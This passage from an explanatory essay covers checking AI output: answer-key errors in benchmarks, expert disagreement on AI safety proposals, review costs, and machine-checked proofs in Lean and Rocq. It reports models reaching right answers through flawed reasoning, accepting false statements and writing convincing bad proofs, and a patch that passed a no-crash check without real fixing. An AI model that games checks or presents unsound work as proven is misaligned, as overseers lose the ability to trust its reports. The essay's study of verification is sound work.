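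The makers revised their paper in response to the audit and reported an 18% error rate from their own check. When a single dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, the figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. So part of the dispute was about how to combine experts' opinions. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of correct answers, independently. At least one will object to 27% of correct answers, but a majority will object to only 3%. But a majority can also outvote the one specialist who knows that an answer is wrong.

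FutureHouse's figure is also an inexact count of wrong answers, because a published paper can be mistaken and an answer that conflicts with it may still be right. But even 18% is a lot for an answer key that experts wrote. If the same rate applied to the whole benchmark, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. In 2026 the benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Scores on it can't be compared directly with scores on the full benchmark, because removing questions changes the difficulty as well as the number of errors.

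### Researchers judging research proposals

For some work, experts can't look the answer up at all. A proposal for an experiment may be well designed and still not worth doing, and nobody may find out for years. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied how well experts agree about such proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6:

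1. Four researchers separately scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

Researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to chance. Talking evidently didn't bring the researchers as a group closer to a common view, but their stated confidence became a better guide to agreement. Agreement on judgments made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%, while agreement on less confident ones fell. The high-confidence figures are rough because each comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

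Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct these errors in a few minutes. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More expertise might eventually settle the differences about facts, but may never settle those about priorities.

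To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by checking those preferences against scores from researchers in the other discussion pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time. The other models were close to chance, with the lowest at about 41%.

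Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting, and scored 48% at a low one. Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to consistently giving too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

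The gap between 60% and 77% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the researchers had talked with a colleague before giving their final scores and the models hadn't. The labels are also only opinions, from a small group whose members agreed at close to chance on most of what they read. In *LigBench* (2026), language models did better on a similar task, matching the choices of researchers with doctoral-level training on 71% to 79% of 100 pairs of research ideas, depending on which quality the researchers were judging.

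*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results to judge research decisions. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed a series of experiments, and a separate AI agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. This doesn't contradict TASTE, because choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem is different from deciding which problems matter. But it does show that a model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong, and outcomes, where available, are better evidence than opinions.

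So knowledge of the field does help experts find errors, especially when they can point to something others can confirm, such as a law that doesn't exist or an input that makes a program fail. When experts give an overall preference, one expert's opinion is a much less reliable guide to another's.

### Safeguards and their cost

Blinding prevents reviewers from favouring or marking down work because of who produced it, but it is seldom complete. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI left these clues in because removing them would have meant altering the work.

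Reviewers should also record a judgment before they hear anyone else's. If one reviewer defers to another, their agreement adds no information. TASTE's researchers judged independently in this way, and its comparison with the other pair shows that two people who have just talked may agree with each other without either being closer to what a third expert would say.

Using several reviewers helps if their mistakes differ. If each is right 82% of the time, as in the GDPval calculation, and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel of three will be right about 91% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that one review costs $86, based on median wages.

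| Procedure | Reviews per item | Right verdicts | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 82% | $86 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 2.29 on average | 92% | $197 |
| Three reviewers every time | 3 | 92% | $258 |

Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as a majority of three, because the third can't outvote two who agree. It costs about a quarter less. The gain in accuracy shrinks if reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and an error that the first two both miss never reaches the third. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI instead sent every problem its engineers found to another team.

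A single review takes up much of the time a model saves. Reviewing a piece of work in GDPval took 109 minutes on average, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is not better than a professional's, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. With GPT-4o, whose work was usually worse, the process is slower than working without the model. Neither figure accounts for the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

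Grading a whole benchmark multiplies the cost. OpenAI took three samples per task from each model on the 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, or 1,980 reviews per model. At $86 per review, that is about $170,000, although graders are presumably quicker when they review the same task again. TASTE's researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing every five questions. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 questions, so the total was 90 hours, or about an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues kept.

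## When an automated check is enough: machine-checked proofs

Expert review is slow and expensive, and some work may not need it. The case for expert review depends on automated checks covering only part of the specification, but in mathematics, and for some properties of software, a computer can check every step of a proof. An argument that only looks right will fail. People then only have to make sure the computer is checking the right claim.

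### Right answers from bad reasoning

Many mathematics benchmarks use a much weaker check of only the final answer. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) whenever a and b are positive. A model might try a = b = 1, where C can't exceed 2, then a = 1 and b = 4, where it can't exceed 2.5, and conclude that C is 2. The answer is right, but two examples can't show that the inequality holds for every other pair. (A proof would expand (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab).) Someone who compared a² with a by trying only 1, 2 and 3 would wrongly conclude that a² is never smaller than a, because a² is smaller when a = 1/2.

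*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models get the right answer without a sound argument. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by olympiad-level medallists. In each, the model must find a constant C or the relation between two expressions, such as ≥ or <. One LLM judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked for one kind of flaw: generalising from a few examples, skipping a step that needs justification, rounding where exact values matter, and miscalculating. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five judges.

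| Model | Right final answer | Right answer and no flaw found | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Marking only the answers would put Grok 3 mini first of these four and o3 last, while checking the steps reverses their positions.

The judges seem accurate enough to support this result. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 80 solutions, and the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.93 out of 1. A single judge that assessed everything at once agreed poorly with people. The weakest of the five judges, the arithmetic judge, matched the human label only 71% of the time. But it failed only 7% of solutions in the main test, so it can't have caused much of the gap.

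Most of the gap came from the judge that looked for skipped steps, which failed 85% of solutions. A skipped step can still be correct, and some of these solutions could probably become proofs with a few more lines. The length limit on answers also sharply lowered some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% in the main test but 43% in a later experiment on 40 of the problems, probably because it had more room to reason.

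These models date from mid-2025, and current ones are far better. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", both in ordinary mathematical prose and in computer-checkable form.

Even a model that is good at proofs can write a convincing bad one. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something plausible but false. GPT-5 accepted the false statement 28.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 33.1%. On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 38.4%. The models may often have been able to spot the error, since even a small model disproved most of the false statements when asked to. An LLM judge classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 240. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from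 2025, so newer models may accept fewer false statements.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The one that mathematicians have adopted most widely is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Using it involves four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using definitions from a library.
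2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

An odd number *n* has the form 2*k* + 1, so a proof that its square is odd has to supply a whole number *m* for which *n*² = 2*m* + 1. The choice *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k* works, because both sides expand to 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1. If the author mistakenly writes 2*k*² − 2*k*, the right-hand side becomes 4*k*² − 4*k* + 1, the two sides no longer match, and Lean rejects the proof. Adding a persuasive explanation won't help, although it might have helped with an LLM judge. Checking that 1, 9 and 25 are odd won't help either, because that leaves the theorem unproved for all other odd numbers.

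Lean is a program too, so it can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could make Lean accept an invalid proof. Keeping the kernel small reduces this risk. In the talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the system's creator, adds that people can export proofs and check them with independent software.

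Lean also lets an author leave something unproved, either by declaring an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, or by writing "sorry" in place of a missing argument. The company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that one "sorry" in a minor result lets Lean accept everything that depends on it. Software can find these gaps, so a careful reader checks for them before trusting a proof.

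Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. When the mathematician who writes the blog tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

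### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as written. It has no way to tell whether that statement is the one its author intended. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean is:

for all *a*, *b*, *c*, *n* in ℕ, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

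In Lean, ℕ includes zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it because a statement can be well-formed and false. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes it.

This mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the faulty version. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because it can lead to what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target". If the author had written *n* = 4 instead of *n* ≥ 3, the statement would be true, a short proof would pass, and a careless reader might believe that the computer had checked Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat proved the case *n* = 4, but the full theorem took more than three centuries to prove.

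An expert can spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena's example is the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of an AI-written library define the groups on the list. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

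Xena argues that the success of Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the definitions are correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would usually be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This is a good argument against many mistakes, but it wouldn't rule out a definition that covered too much, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

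### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but as Xena notes, the three withdrawn ones did not. Their error, a wrong sign, is the sort that Lean catches, as in the example of the odd square. The reason to trust a checked proof is how the checking works, since the withdrawals are only weak evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three were withdrawn because of the same mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single mistake would more likely than not have occurred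 in manuscripts without code even if Lean made no difference.

Lean code attached to a manuscript doesn't always cover its main claim. Of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the main theorem. The goal of one manuscript is to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a more limited result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and according to Xena, it probably released the manuscripts before finishing all the code. As of November, nobody had systematically compared the other formal statements with the manuscripts, although Xena saw no reason to expect problems.

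### Proofs about software

Programs follow exact rules, so people can prove theorems about them too. Proofs avoid the main weakness of test suites, which cover only some inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

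The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each fuzz test became a formal claim that the program would never crash, misuse memory or fail one of the test's built-in checks. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the proofs. They cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 places where a fuzz test calls a library. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Even with the size limit, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

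The proofs were also useful before they were finished. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

But never crashing is a small part of what a library should do. A function that ignored its input and returned immediately would never crash, and it would satisfy the claim unless the fuzz test also checked the result. jKali's patch for the charting library stopped a crash in much the same way. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults like this, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

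OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. This stronger claim covers more of the program's behaviour and is much closer to proving it correct, because engineers had already written down in detail what the program should do.

Even a proof that a program behaves correctly covers only that program's own code. De Moura describes how an AI model rewrote zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a programmer then ran a fuzzer on it and found a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that any Lean program needs to run. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover the runtime.

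Proofs about compiled programs, like those in Anthropic's project, require less trust than proofs about source code. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and it can introduce errors that a proof about the source code would miss. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a program compiled for x86, a processor design much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of the processor.

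### Which work can have a complete check

A complete check requires someone to state the requirement exactly, which can be difficult even for a short program. If the specification is wrong, a proof that the program meets it is worth little. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write programs in Lean and prove them correct. With the help of AI agents, they found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of 161 tasks, although the benchmark's makers had accepted every one. Some of the 80 may be matters of interpretation, since a description in ordinary English can have several defensible readings.

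Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications are now the bottleneck because AI has made proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that does this kind of verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but CLEVER's faults support it.

Machine-checked proofs save the most expert time when the claim is much shorter than the proof. An expert can read the two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the few definitions behind it, without reading any of the 13 million lines that prove it. A claim that a program never crashes is also short, but the full specification of a large program might be nearly as long as the program, and someone would have to check it for mistakes.

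A bug report is usually far from a full specification. For some patches, a developer could write a full specification and have a model prove that the new code meets it. That would settle whether the patch works, but a maintainer would still have to decide whether to merge it. Projects already check exact standards, such as formatting rules, automatically. But nobody has an exact definition of readable code, or of code that fits well with the rest of a project, and even maintainers sometimes disagree about these qualities.

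Laboratory advice is even harder to prove correct. A proof that the advice will work would need an exact model of the cells, reagents, equipment and the skill of the person following it, and no such model exists for the experiments in the virology test. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions about an experiment, but only laboratory work can show whether those assumptions are true.
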